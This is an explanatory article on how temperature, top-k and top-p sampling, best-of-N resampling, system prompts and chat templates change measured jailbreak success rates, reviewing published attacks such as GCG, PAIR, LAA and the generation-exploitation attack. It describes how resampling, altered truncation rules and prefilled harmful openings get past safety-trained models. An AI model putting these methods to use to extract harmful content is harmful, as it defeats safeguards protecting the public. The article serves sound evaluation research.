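# How decoding settings, system prompts and chat templates change measured jailbreak success

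## How a chat model answers, and how attack success is measured

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, such as a phishing email. Researchers compare jailbreaks, and the models that face them, by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets an answer that a judge counts as harmful. The judge may be a person, a list of keywords or another model. Researchers measure each rate in one configuration, which covers everything that shapes the answer apart from the model's weights and the attack: the rule for choosing each word, the limit on length, the instructions placed before the conversation, the format in which the text reaches the model, and the software that runs it. The same attack on the same model can have different success rates in different configurations. Following a harmless question through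 the model shows where each setting applies.

### From a question to a sequence of tokens

Suppose a customer types "Where is my parcel?" into the help window of an online shop. The model receives this question along with the shop's system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer or operator of an application normally places before the conversation. The shop's prompt might tell the model to be polite and to discuss only orders. The application now holds two messages, one with the system role and one with the user role.

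Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for open models, explains that chat models, like other language models, continue a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks). They have no input slot for a list of messages, so a fixed format called the chat template turns the conversation into a single sequence. The template puts control tokens around the messages to mark roles and the start and end of turns. It usually finishes with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that the natural continuation is an answer. Formats differ from model to model. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives the examples of Mistral's instruction-following model, which was trained on conversations with control tokens around each user message, and BlenderBot, a chatbot trained without them.

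Customers of a hosted model submit messages by role but don't see how the service joins them into one string. They can't control that step either, as *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing models against jailbreaks, points out. A researcher who downloads a model and runs it locally controls every step and has to make every choice. The *chat templates* instructions for lm-evaluation-harness, a program that runs tests on models, list the template and the system prompt as separate command-line options, so a researcher can switch on either, both or neither.

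### Choosing the next token

The model now assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The scores depend on the whole sequence so far, because the attention mechanism lets the last position use information from all earlier ones. The system prompt and the control tokens therefore influence the scores, just as the customer's words do.

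The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which divides the scores before sampling. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is $e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$. Changing the temperature therefore widens or narrows the gaps between token probabilities but doesn't change their order.

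Shrink the vocabulary to four words that might open the shop's answer, and give them the scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, use for a worked example. The probabilities are then:

| Temperature | "Your" | "Please" | "Orders" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
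| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

Between the first row and the last, the chance of "No" rises from under one in a thousand to about one in thirteen.

A decoding rule picks one token from the row. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which is "Your" at every temperature. The formula would divide by zero at $T = 0$, but software that accepts a temperature of 0 usually uses greedy decoding, so "temperature 0" and "greedy decoding" have come to mean the same setting. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, so a researcher can repeat it by fixing the generator's starting value (the seed), if everything else in the computation stays the same.

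Two common rules trim the list before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With k = 2 at temperature 1, "Your" gets 0.76, "Please" gets 0.24, and the other two words can't be drawn. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. With p = 0.9 at temperature 1, the first two words reach only 0.839, so "Orders" stays in and the three words get 0.65, 0.21 and 0.14 after rescaling. At temperature 0.5 the first two words already pass 0.9, so "Orders" drops out. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p sampling to let the number of candidates vary in this way. A fixed k keeps the same number whether the probability is concentrated on a few tokens or spread over many, and temperature alone leaves a long tail of poor candidates that can still be drawn.

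These settings interact, so a published temperature is of little use without the others. With k = 2, "No" cannot be the first word of the answer at any temperature. With p = 0.9, it is excluded at temperature 2 but can be sampled at 2.5, because the combined probability of the other three words is then just under 0.9.

After the decoding rule picks each token, the software appends it to the sequence and the model scores the vocabulary again. This continues until the model produces a token that marks the end of its turn, or the answer reaches the output cap, the largest number of tokens the target model may generate in an evaluation. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one unlikely draw near the start can change the rest of the answer. An answer that opens with "Your" is more likely to give a delivery date than one that opens with "No". For a harmful request, an early token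 can likewise determine whether the model refuses or answers.

### Attacks and judges

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), one of the field's standard benchmarks, defines the jailbreaker's task as a search for a prompt. The jailbreaker starts with a target model (the model under attack) and a harmful goal, and a prompt succeeds if a judge, shown the goal and the model's answer, returns "true". Because the judge is part of the definition, changing the judge changes the task.

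The oldest automatic judges look for stock refusal phrases and count any answer without one as a success. Others are models, either trained to judge or given written scoring instructions. Chao and colleagues compared six judges in use in 2024 with the majority vote of three experts on 300 pairs of prompts and answers. The phrase-matching judge agreed with the experts in 56.0% of cases and marked 64.2% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks. Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model given a prompt written for judging, agreed with the experts in 90.7% of cases.

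The choice of scoring method can move an attack from best to worst in a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on 50 harmful requests against three open models (Llama 2, Vicuna and the newer Qwen3). One attack translated each request into languages that are rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% by phrase matching, the highest of the eight, but 2.7%, the lowest, when a model scored the answers for refusal, specificity and convincingness. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

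Even careful judges may use different criteria. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), another standard benchmark, counts an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, so a malicious program with a bug in it still counts. This rule is meant to separate a model's skill from its safeguards. A judge that rewards specific and convincing answers partly measures skill as well, which can make a weak model look safer.

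Five attacks recur in experiments on configuration. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) appends a suffix to the request and optimises it until the model is likely to open its answer by complying. To do this, it uses the model's gradients, which show how each token affects the output. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a second language model rewrites the prompt over several rounds, based on the target model's answers. AutoDAN evolves human-written jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. LAA, which Chao and colleagues list as "Prompt with RS", combines a template hand-tuned for the target model with a random search for a suffix. Best-of-N sends many randomly altered copies of a request until one succeeds.

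Attacks have their own settings, which also affect the success rate. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR on Mistral-7B with three sets of instructions for the attacking model and one, two or three rounds of rewriting. The nine success rates ranged from 17% to 69%. They call each combination a "configuration", which can be confusing because they varied only the attack and kept the setup around it fixed.

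### The rate as a function of five things

A formula keeps these influences apart. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write a model's response as $R = L(P; \phi)$, where $L$ is the system under test, $P$ is the prompt, and $\phi$ stands for the configuration: system prompt, temperature, decoding scheme, maximum number of tokens and whatever other settings govern $L$. An attack is a transformation $\tau$ that turns a harmful request $P$ into a new prompt $\tau(P)$. The judge $J$ looks at the response and the original request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. For a set $D$ of $n$ requests with one answer each, the attack success rate is

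$$\mathrm{ASR}(L, \tau, D, J, \phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i); \phi);\, P_i\big)$$

This is the single-response success rate. Some studies collect K responses per request and count the request as a success if any of them is harmful. This best-of-K success rate is generally higher. Both rates are fractions of requests, but Chouldechova and colleagues find the usual name, "attack success rate", misleading because it suggests a fraction of attacks.

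The rate is also an estimate. A test set is a sample of the requests that someone might make, and whenever the model samples its output, each answer is a random draw too. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate that in a typical case, with 75 successes on 150 requests, the 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. That interval accounts for the sampling of requests but not for randomness in the answers. On a test set of that size, a difference of a few points between two configurations may be due to chance.

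Papers often omit some or all of the fifth argument, $\phi$, from their notation. Chouldechova and colleagues drop it whenever they consider a single configuration. This is harmless within one experiment, but it can mislead a reader who compares the result with another laboratory's. Mazeika and colleagues keep one element of $\phi$ in their formula, the number of generated tokens, which they capped at 512, and they assume greedy decoding in the surrounding text. Chao and colleagues, in the same year, also chose greedy decoding but set a default of 150 tokens. Nguyen and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.8 with top-k 40 and top-p 0.9 for Llama 2 and Vicuna, and at temperature 0.6 with top-k 20 for Qwen3. They report rates for the three models together, and part of any difference between Qwen3 and the other two could come from the decoding settings.

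Configuration can also affect a measurement twice, first when the attack is built and again when it is tested. GCG and PAIR build their prompts by trying them on a model that runs with some system prompt and chat template. The attacker then sends the finished prompt to a target whose configuration may differ. A low success rate on the target could mean that the model is robust, or that the attacker tuned the prompt for a different configuration.

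Papers often omit the details readers need to tell these cases apart. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which rebuilt 30 published attacks from their papers, reports that some of those papers leave out the decoding settings, the number of retries, or how the conversation was converted to a string. Beyer and colleagues also criticize papers for not reporting chat templates or quantization, the rounding of a model's weights to save memory.

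When a paper reports that an attack succeeds on 60% of requests, that figure may depend on $\phi$ as well as on the attack and the model. Using the formula, we can test how much $\phi$ matters by holding the model, the attack, the requests and the judge fixed and changing one element of the configuration at a time.

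## Temperature and sampling rules: the chance that a single answer is harmful

Raising the temperature makes a harmful answer more likely for requests that the model would refuse under greedy decoding, and less likely for requests that it would answer. The measured single-response success rate averages over both kinds of request, so it can rise, fall or barely change, depending on the model and the attack.

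### Two requests at three temperatures

Suppose that the first token settles the matter and that only two tokens can open the answer: "Sorry", which leads to a refusal, and "Sure", which leads to a harmful answer. The softmax formula then reduces to

$$P_T(\text{comply}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{d/T}}$$

where $d$ is the score of "Sorry" minus the score of "Sure". For request A, refusal leads by 3 points. For request B the attack works better, and compliance leads by 1 point. The chances of a harmful answer are:

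| Temperature | Request A | Request B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

Between temperatures 1 and 2, the chance of a harmful answer nearly quadruples for request A and falls by 11 percentage points for request B, but the average rises by just over one point.

Both chances move towards one half as the temperature rises, so whether the average success rate rises or falls depends on the mix of requests. With 90 requests like A and 10 like B, the rate is 10% at temperature 0, 12% at temperature 1 and 23% at temperature 2. With 10 like A and 90 like B, it is 90%, 66% and 58% at the same temperatures. Low rates therefore tend to rise with temperature and high rates tend to fall. A large enough lead for refusal keeps compliance rare even at high temperatures. With a lead of 10 points, the model complies less than 1% of the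 time at temperature 2.

A high temperature can garble a long answer because it makes implausible tokens more likely. In an example from *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), these tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. A 500-token answer will then almost certainly contain at least one, and the rest of the answer builds on that mistake. A judge that looks for useful harmful content will reject a garbled answer, so the success rate can fall even while the model refuses less often. A phrase-matching judge may count the same answer as a success.

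### What experiments have found

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) ran the main tests in *Jailbroken* at temperature 0, then repeated three of the strongest attacks on GPT-4 at temperature 1, with five answers to each of 32 harmful requests. The success rate of the strongest attack, which combined several simpler ones, fell from 94% to 84%. A role-play prompt from a jailbreak-sharing website went from 75% to 76%, and another combination attack from 69% to 74%. They judged the results qualitatively the same. The attack closest to 100% was the only one that fell, as the two-request example would suggest, but a ten-point drop is only about three requests out of 32.

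*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a larger change in Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. With the model in its default state, the success rate of LAA, the template-and-suffix attack, rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. If one token decided each answer and refusal had the same lead on every request refused at temperature 0, that lead would have to be about 1.5 points. Park and colleagues suggest that LAA relies partly on the randomness of decoding, and note that its inventors reported results at temperature 1. The original papers used temperature 0.7 for AutoDAN and 0 for PAIR, so comparing the three attacks' published rates also compares different temperatures.

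PAIR's rates on the same model stayed between 0% and 18% and showed no clear trend. Park and colleagues also ran each attack with system prompts that gave the model different personalities. LAA's success rates varied most across these prompts at temperature 0 and converged as the temperature rose, while AutoDAN's started out similar and diverged. Park and colleagues suggest that AutoDAN's prompt constrains the greedy answer so tightly that the personality has little effect until sampling loosens the constraint.

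The two-token formula allows for both patterns. Greedy decoding depends only on which token leads, while sampling also depends on the size of the lead. If a system prompt turns a narrow lead for refusal into a narrow lead for compliance, the model switches from refusing to complying at temperature 0, but the chance of compliance changes much less at temperature 1. If the prompt instead reduces refusal's lead from 3 points to 1, the model still refuses at temperature 0, but the chance of compliance at temperature 1 rises from 5% to 27%.

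Results on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also differ. Chen, Han and colleagues (*Strong but Brittle*, 2025) found that temperatures from 0.0 to 1.6 had only a marginal effect on attacks against models that reason about safety before answering. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, 2026) trained models to decide whether to refuse before they start reasoning, and found that attack success rose with temperature. The rise was marked above 0.8 on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts. Changing top-p and top-k had a milder effect. The training had already brought success rates close to zero in most of the main tests (the PAIR attack succeeded on at most 3.7% of requests), so changes in sampling could raise the rates much more than lower them.

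In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models, including several from 2026, a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. They took the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding and sampled new answers at temperature 2.0, which is unusually high, with a rule that trims unlikely tokens. On average, 91.9% of the sampled answers were still coherent refusals, with a range from 84% to 98% across the models. The share that turned into harmful answers must be smaller than the remaining 8.1%, because some of the new answers were incoherent and some of the refused prompts were harmless. The experiment can't show the net effect of sampling on a success rate, because it leaves out the harmful prompts that the models answered under greedy decoding and might refuse when sampled.

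Temperature therefore matters most for a single answer when the model scores refusal and compliance similarly on many requests and slightly favors the same choice on most of them. *The Great Pretender* (2026) gives the example of an attack that succeeds 10% of the time at temperature 0 and might succeed 40% of the time at temperature 1. That is plausible for a weak attack on a model that only narrowly refuses, but an attack that already succeeds on nearly every request is more likely to succeed less often at a higher temperature. Researchers have attributed large gains to decoding settings, but Chouldechova and colleagues, who compared 49 settings, trace some of those gains to high-randomness settings combined with taking the best of many answers.

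### Steady averages and unstable answers

A success rate can stay much the same while the outcomes of individual requests change. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured these changes by repeating 876 harmful requests from two benchmarks, without any jailbreak attack. The study tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of the temperatures 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, and with top-k and top-p sampling off. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the 70,080 answers as refusals, partial compliance or full compliance.

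Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a request's answers that carry its most common label:

$$\mathrm{SSI} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of answers with label $c$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 fully compliant ones, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. An index of 1 means all the answers carry the same label, so even an unsafe model that complied every time would score 1.

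Larsen also counts "flips", requests whose answers do not all carry the same label. Among the five answers at a single temperature, the average flip rate across the four models was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The rate at temperature 0 was above zero because of small numerical differences between runs and inconsistent labelling by the judge. The share of fully compliant answers was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, so a low rate fell, contrary to the tendency in the two-request example. Larsen tentatively suggests that the models produced less coherent text at that temperature and so engaged less with the requests.

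Some of this instability depends on the scoring. With three labels, a change from refusal to partial compliance counts as a flip. Across all 20 answers, the average flip rate was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance, and 11.4% when they counted as refusals. The two lower figures are more relevant to attack success rates, because the judge normally gives a yes-or-no verdict. Instability was also concentrated in requests where the harm is debatable. The index was below 0.8 for 89.3% of the requests about copyright, but for none of the 15 about self-harm.

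To measure how often a single answer is unrepresentative, Larsen drew one of Llama 3.1 8B's 20 answers to each request at random and compared its label with the majority label. The labels differed for about 7.5% of requests (the paper's discussion gives 7.6%). When Larsen compared answers only with others at the same temperature, the rate rose from 1.3% at temperature 0 to 9.7% at temperature 1. These figures are somewhat too low because the drawn answer also counts towards the majority.

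The errors in Larsen's test concern individual requests and don't carry over directly to the success rate. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a request 40% of the time. The majority label is then "refusal", so Larsen's test counts any harmful answer as a misclassification. For the single-response success rate, that answer is a valid sample, and over many requests such samples average out to the right figure. If one in five of the 876 requests had a 50% chance of a harmful answer and the outcomes of the rest were certain, randomness in the answers would give the overall rate a standard deviation of only about 0.8 percentage points. On a set of 50 requests, it would be about 3.2 points. One answer per request can therefore be enough to estimate a rate on a large test set, but it is weak evidence that the model will always refuse a particular request.

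### Top-k, top-p and the search for a harmful answer

Temperature changes the probability of a harmful answer, but a truncation rule can reduce it to zero. For request A at temperature 1, "Sorry" has a probability of 0.953. Under top-p sampling with p = 0.9, that token alone passes the threshold, so the model can never open with "Sure". Above a temperature of about 1.37, the probability of "Sorry" drops below 0.9, "Sure" becomes possible again, and the chance of a harmful answer jumps from zero to 10%. Top-k sampling with k = 2 or more keeps "Sure" available at every temperature above 0.

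Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, studied which harmful answers remain possible under different rules. They define a "jailbreak oracle", a procedure that takes a model, a prompt $P$, a decoding rule and a judge $J$, and determines whether there is an answer $\hat r$ such that

$$q(\hat r) \ge \varepsilon\,\bar q_n \quad \text{and} \quad J(\hat r; P) = 1$$

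Here $q(\hat r)$ is the probability of generating exactly that answer under the rule, $n$ is its length in tokens, and $\bar q_n$ is the expected probability of the first $n$ tokens of an answer sampled under the same rule. The tester chooses $\varepsilon$. The threshold has to be relative because any particular long answer, harmful or not, is extremely unlikely.

Nobody can check every possible answer, so Lin and colleagues built a search program. It first samples ten answers normally. If none is both harmful and probable enough, the program explores other continuations token by token, guided by a model that scores how promising each one looks. It tries unlikely openings and doesn't discard an answer just because it starts with a refusal, since models sometimes refuse and then comply. The program had ten minutes for each of 128 harmful requests.

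On Llama 3.1 8B, with $\varepsilon$ set to one in 10,000, the search found a harmful answer for 24% of requests under the model's default settings (top-p 0.9, temperature 0.6). Under top-k sampling it found one for more than 90%, whether k was 5, 10 or 20. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to what each rule does when nearly all the probability is on refusing. Top-p then removes most of the alternatives, while top-k always keeps the same number of tokens, including some that lead away from a refusal.

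Request A shows why these percentages are not attack success rates. At temperature 0.6, "Sorry" has a probability of 0.993. Switching from top-p to top-k makes "Sure" possible again, so the search can find a harmful answer. But the model would open with "Sure" in only 0.7% of its answers, so the single-response success rate would rise by less than one percentage point. The success rate depends on the combined probability of all harmful answers, whereas the oracle needs only one answer above the threshold.

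The threshold also depends on the decoding rule. A rule that spreads probability over more tokens makes each typical answer less probable, which lowers the probability that a harmful answer has to reach. Lin and colleagues say their value of $\varepsilon$ corresponds to jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations. However, their definition compares the probability of one specific answer with that of a typical answer, which doesn't measure how often harmful answers occur.

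A search that finds no harmful answer is weak evidence that none exists, and Lin and colleagues present their results as lower bounds on vulnerability. Under the default settings, the search on Llama 3.1 8B ran out of time for 69.5% of requests. For 30 requests, the search found harmful answers under the alternative settings but not under the defaults, which Lin and colleagues took as a sign that safety training may overfit to the default settings. The time limit weakens this inference, because a longer search might have found harmful answers to some of those requests under the default settings too.

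TAP, an automated jailbreak attack, succeeded on 13% of requests against Qwen 3 8B under greedy decoding, but a search of the model's possible answers found harmful ones for 47% of the same prompts. Lin and colleagues conclude that greedy testing severely underestimates vulnerability. That is a fair conclusion about an attacker who can sample many answers or steer the decoding, but the search doesn't measure how likely a single sampled answer is to be harmful.

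## Attacks that change only the generation settings

Anyone who runs an open model can choose its decoding settings and generate as many answers as the hardware allows. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues exploited this in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023). They kept each harmful request unchanged, varied only the settings, and reported that this broke safety-trained open models more often than GCG, which uses the model's gradients to optimise a suffix. The weakness they found is real, but they compared 392 attempts per request for their own attack with only one for GCG.

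### One answer against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues reconstruct the comparison between the generation-settings attack and GCG, which used the chat version of Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023. The generation-settings attack used 49 configurations that differed in temperature (up to 1.0), top-k or top-p. The model answered each request eight times in each configuration, giving 392 answers per request. A scoring model selected the answer it rated most harmful, and a judge (a classifier that Huang and colleagues had trained) determined whether that answer counted as a success. GCG optimised a suffix for 500 steps on each request in one fixed configuration, and the model then answered the request with the final suffix once. The success rates were 0.89 for the generation-settings attack and 0.31 for GCG.

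The second figure is a single-response success rate. The first is close to a best-of-392 success rate, because a single harmful answer among the 392 can be enough. Let $p_i$ be the chance that one answer to request $i$ is harmful, and suppose that the answers are independent draws in one configuration. The expected rates over $n$ requests are then

$$\text{single-response} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{best-of-}K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

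The term $(1-p_i)^K$ is the chance that all K answers are harmless. If the answers come from several configurations, this chance is the product of a separate factor for each answer.

Sampling more answers per request can raise the reported success rate even if no setting makes harmful answers more likely. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 8% with eight answers and 98% with 392. If each answer has a 0.1% chance, 392 answers still include a harmful one about a third of the time.

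The 0.89 may understate the best-of-392 rate, because the judge saw only the answer that the scoring model picked and could have missed a harmful answer ranked lower. In their own runs, Chouldechova and colleagues found that this selection step lowered the rate only modestly.

A single-response success rate can't be converted into a best-of-392 rate, or the reverse. Suppose that GCG's suffix always works on 31 requests out of 100 and never on the rest. Its single-response and best-of-392 rates are then both 0.31. If the suffix instead works 31% of the time on every request, the single-response rate is still 0.31, but the best-of-392 rate is practically 1. A best-of-392 rate of 0.89 requires only one harmful answer for each successful request, or about one answer in 440 overall. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to judging one treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year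 survival. For a closer match, they suggest taking 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produces on its way to the final one and counting a request as a success if any of them works.

### What the settings contribute

Even if the objection is right, some settings might also make a single answer more dangerous. To test this, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, using Huang and colleagues' 100 MaliciousInstruct requests. They collected 49 answers to each request in each of the 49 configurations, or 240,100 answers per model, so they could calculate both rates for every configuration. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0.

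Single-response success on the 13B model stayed near 0.2 in almost every configuration, changing only at the highest temperatures. The 7B model showed a clearer rise with temperature. Best-of-49 success increased with temperature, k and p. The single-response results partly contradict the original claim that certain decoding strategies make the models more vulnerable, if that claim refers to single answers.

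The two rates can diverge because the best-of-49 rate depends on how harmful answers are spread across requests. Suppose 20 of 100 requests always get a harmful answer and 80 never do. The single-response rate and the best-of-49 rate are then both 0.20. If every request instead gets a harmful answer 20% of the time, the single-response rate is the same, but nearly every request gets at least one harmful answer in 49 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues' histograms for individual requests show a partial move from the first pattern towards the second as the temperature rises. The chance of success falls for many requests, while others that had practically no chance gain a small one.

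The two requests from the discussion of temperature behave the same way. Refusal leads by 3 points for request A, and compliance leads by 1 point for request B. With 50 answers to each, the success rates are:

| Temperature | Single response, average | Best of 50, request A | Best of 50, request B | Best of 50, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
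| 1 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowers the average success rate for a single response by 11 percentage points but nearly doubles the best-of-50 average. Request B becomes somewhat less likely to succeed on each try, but this hardly matters over 50 tries. Request A's chance of success on each try rises from zero to about one in 21, which gives it a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries.

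The effect of p has a similar explanation. At temperature 1, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 removes the compliant opening for request A, so the best-of-50 average is 0.50, compared with 0.96 without truncation (p = 1). The single-response average barely changes, from 0.37 to 0.39. Top-k sampling with k = 1 is greedy decoding, so sampling more answers should add nothing. Raising k can let in lower-ranked compliant openings.

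The attack in this example doesn't depend on varying the settings. Splitting the 50 answers equally between temperatures 0 and 1 lowers the best-of-50 average from 0.96 to 0.85, because the 25 answers to request A at temperature 0 are all the same refusal. Varying the settings helps mainly when the attacker doesn't know in advance which setting will work best.

A newer model shows the same pattern. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sent 100 unmodified HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B. In preliminary runs, the single-response rate was 0.12 at both temperature 0.7 and temperature 1, while the rate with 100 answers per request was 0.44 at temperature 0.7 and 0.56 at temperature 1.

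When Beyer and colleagues took 1,000 answers per request, success peaked near temperature 1 and dropped sharply at higher temperatures as the text became incoherent. The two-request example has no such peak because it follows only the first token.

### A small case with three answers

The number of answers doesn't have to be large to confuse the two effects. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack*, introduced DAP, an attack that buries a harmful request inside a long, unrelated task. They tested it on 50 requests, normally with one answer at temperature 0. To study temperature, they switched to temperature 1 and, because the output was now random, took three answers and counted a success if any of them was harmful. The target models both date from 2023:

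| Target model and number of DAP templates | Temperature 0, one answer per template | Temperature 1, three answers per template |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, best template | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, five templates | 87.3% | 100% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), best template | 66.7% | 65.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), five templates | 77.3% | 100% |

In the rows with five templates, a request succeeds if any template works, so the change raises the number of chances from five to 15. Xiao and colleagues take the two 100% scores as a sign that the attack has potential when combined with other decoding methods, but the extra chances could account for much or all of the increase.

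The table gives little information about the effect of temperature. If 80% of requests succeed at least once in three tries, the share of harmful answers at temperature 1 could be anywhere from 27% (one harmful answer for each successful request) to 80% (three for each). The single-response rate on Llama 2 may therefore have risen from 70% or fallen by more than half. For ChatGPT with the best template, the share can't exceed 65.3%, so these results give no sign that temperature made a single answer more likely to be harmful. A column for a single answer at temperature 1 would have separated the effect of temperature from the effect of repeated tries.

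### Asking the same question 50 times

If extra answers alone can raise a success rate this much, a jailbreak that gets many answers should have to outperform an unmodified request that gets just as many. Chouldechova and colleagues applied this test to a study by Junjie Chu and colleagues (2024) that covers 17 jailbreak methods and eight models. The study allowed about 50 tries per request for each attack but only one answer for the baseline, the unmodified request. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline success rate was 0.31, and the strongest attack, LAA, reached 0.88.

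Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack and took 50 answers to each at temperature 2.0. The success rate was 0.83, while many of the other attacks in the original comparison had scored below 0.6 on this model. On these figures, most of LAA's apparent advantage over the plain request disappears once the plain request gets a similar number of tries. Park and colleagues suggest that LAA's own success may also depend partly on random sampling.

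The five-point gap between 0.83 and 0.88 doesn't show which method is stronger, because the two figures come from different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most answers, but they used the classifier from the generation-settings attack, and another experiment gives reason to doubt its verdicts on repeated samples. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each, at temperature 0.8. A classifier from the same 2023 work counted 80% of the requests as successes. Qwen3, used as a judge, counted 50%, and an informal reading by one of the researchers put the figure at about 42%. Some answers contained words from the request but made no sense. At temperature 2.0, incoherent answers are probably more common, so 0.83 may be a considerable overestimate. (With more answers, a judge also has more opportunities to make a mistake.)

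Even the lower estimates show that repetition matters. With one answer per request, none of the 50 unmodified requests succeeded against Llama 2 7B under any of the judges Nguyen and colleagues used. They ran the model in Ollama at its default temperature, so these results did not require an unusual setting.

The choice of requests can also inflate measured success, because the judge may count an answer to a harmless question as a successful jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests and found that many could be answered without breaking any reasonable reading of the usage policies they were meant to violate. One request is for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would be a clear violation, seven would be borderline and two would be clearly acceptable.

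Harmless requests raise the measured success rate both with and without an attack. Suppose 50 of the 160 requests were harmless and both methods succeeded on all of them. On the remaining 110, the baseline would succeed about 75% of the time instead of 83%, and LAA about 83% instead of 88%. The gap would widen only from five points to seven, but the original 83% and 88% would both overstate how often the model helps with something harmful.

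### A real weakness, but no proven lead over GCG

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that random sampling can break a safety-trained model because safety training at the time mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. Llama 2 7B opened 96.1% of its answers to one set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". If sampling produces a different opening, little stops the model from continuing with harmful content. To test this, they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue, and 42.1% of the results were harmful.

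They also ran the generation-settings attack themselves on Llama 2 7B. It succeeded on 84.3% of the MaliciousInstruct requests and on 54.9% of HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests. Without an attack, the model gave harmful answers to at most 1.5% of the HEx-PHI requests.

Further training on examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal cut the attack's success rate to 1.0% on MaliciousInstruct and 11.3% on HEx-PHI. This drop is good evidence that the attack exploits a real property of the model. If the original rates had come mostly from a judge mistaking random text for harmful answers, they should have fallen less.

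GCG's success rate on HEx-PHI fell from 36.5% to 18.4% after the extra training. The generation-settings attack succeeded more often than GCG on the original model and less often on the retrained one. These results don't show which attack is stronger, because the generation-settings attack draws many answers and the figures don't separate the effect of the settings from that of the repeated draws. But the reversal suggests that the ranking depends on how deep a model's safety training goes.

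Beyer and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 8B come closer to a like-for-like test. When they sampled 50 answers to each unmodified request, 46% of the requests succeeded. With 50 answers to GCG's final prompt, the rate was 65% in one set of results and 79% in another, up from 32% and 37% with a single answer. GCG didn't get these extra answers in the 2023 comparison. It beat plain resampling with 50 answers each, and plain resampling needed 1,000 answers to reach 65%. The test doesn't reproduce the 2023 attack exactly, because it didn't cycle through 49 configurations.

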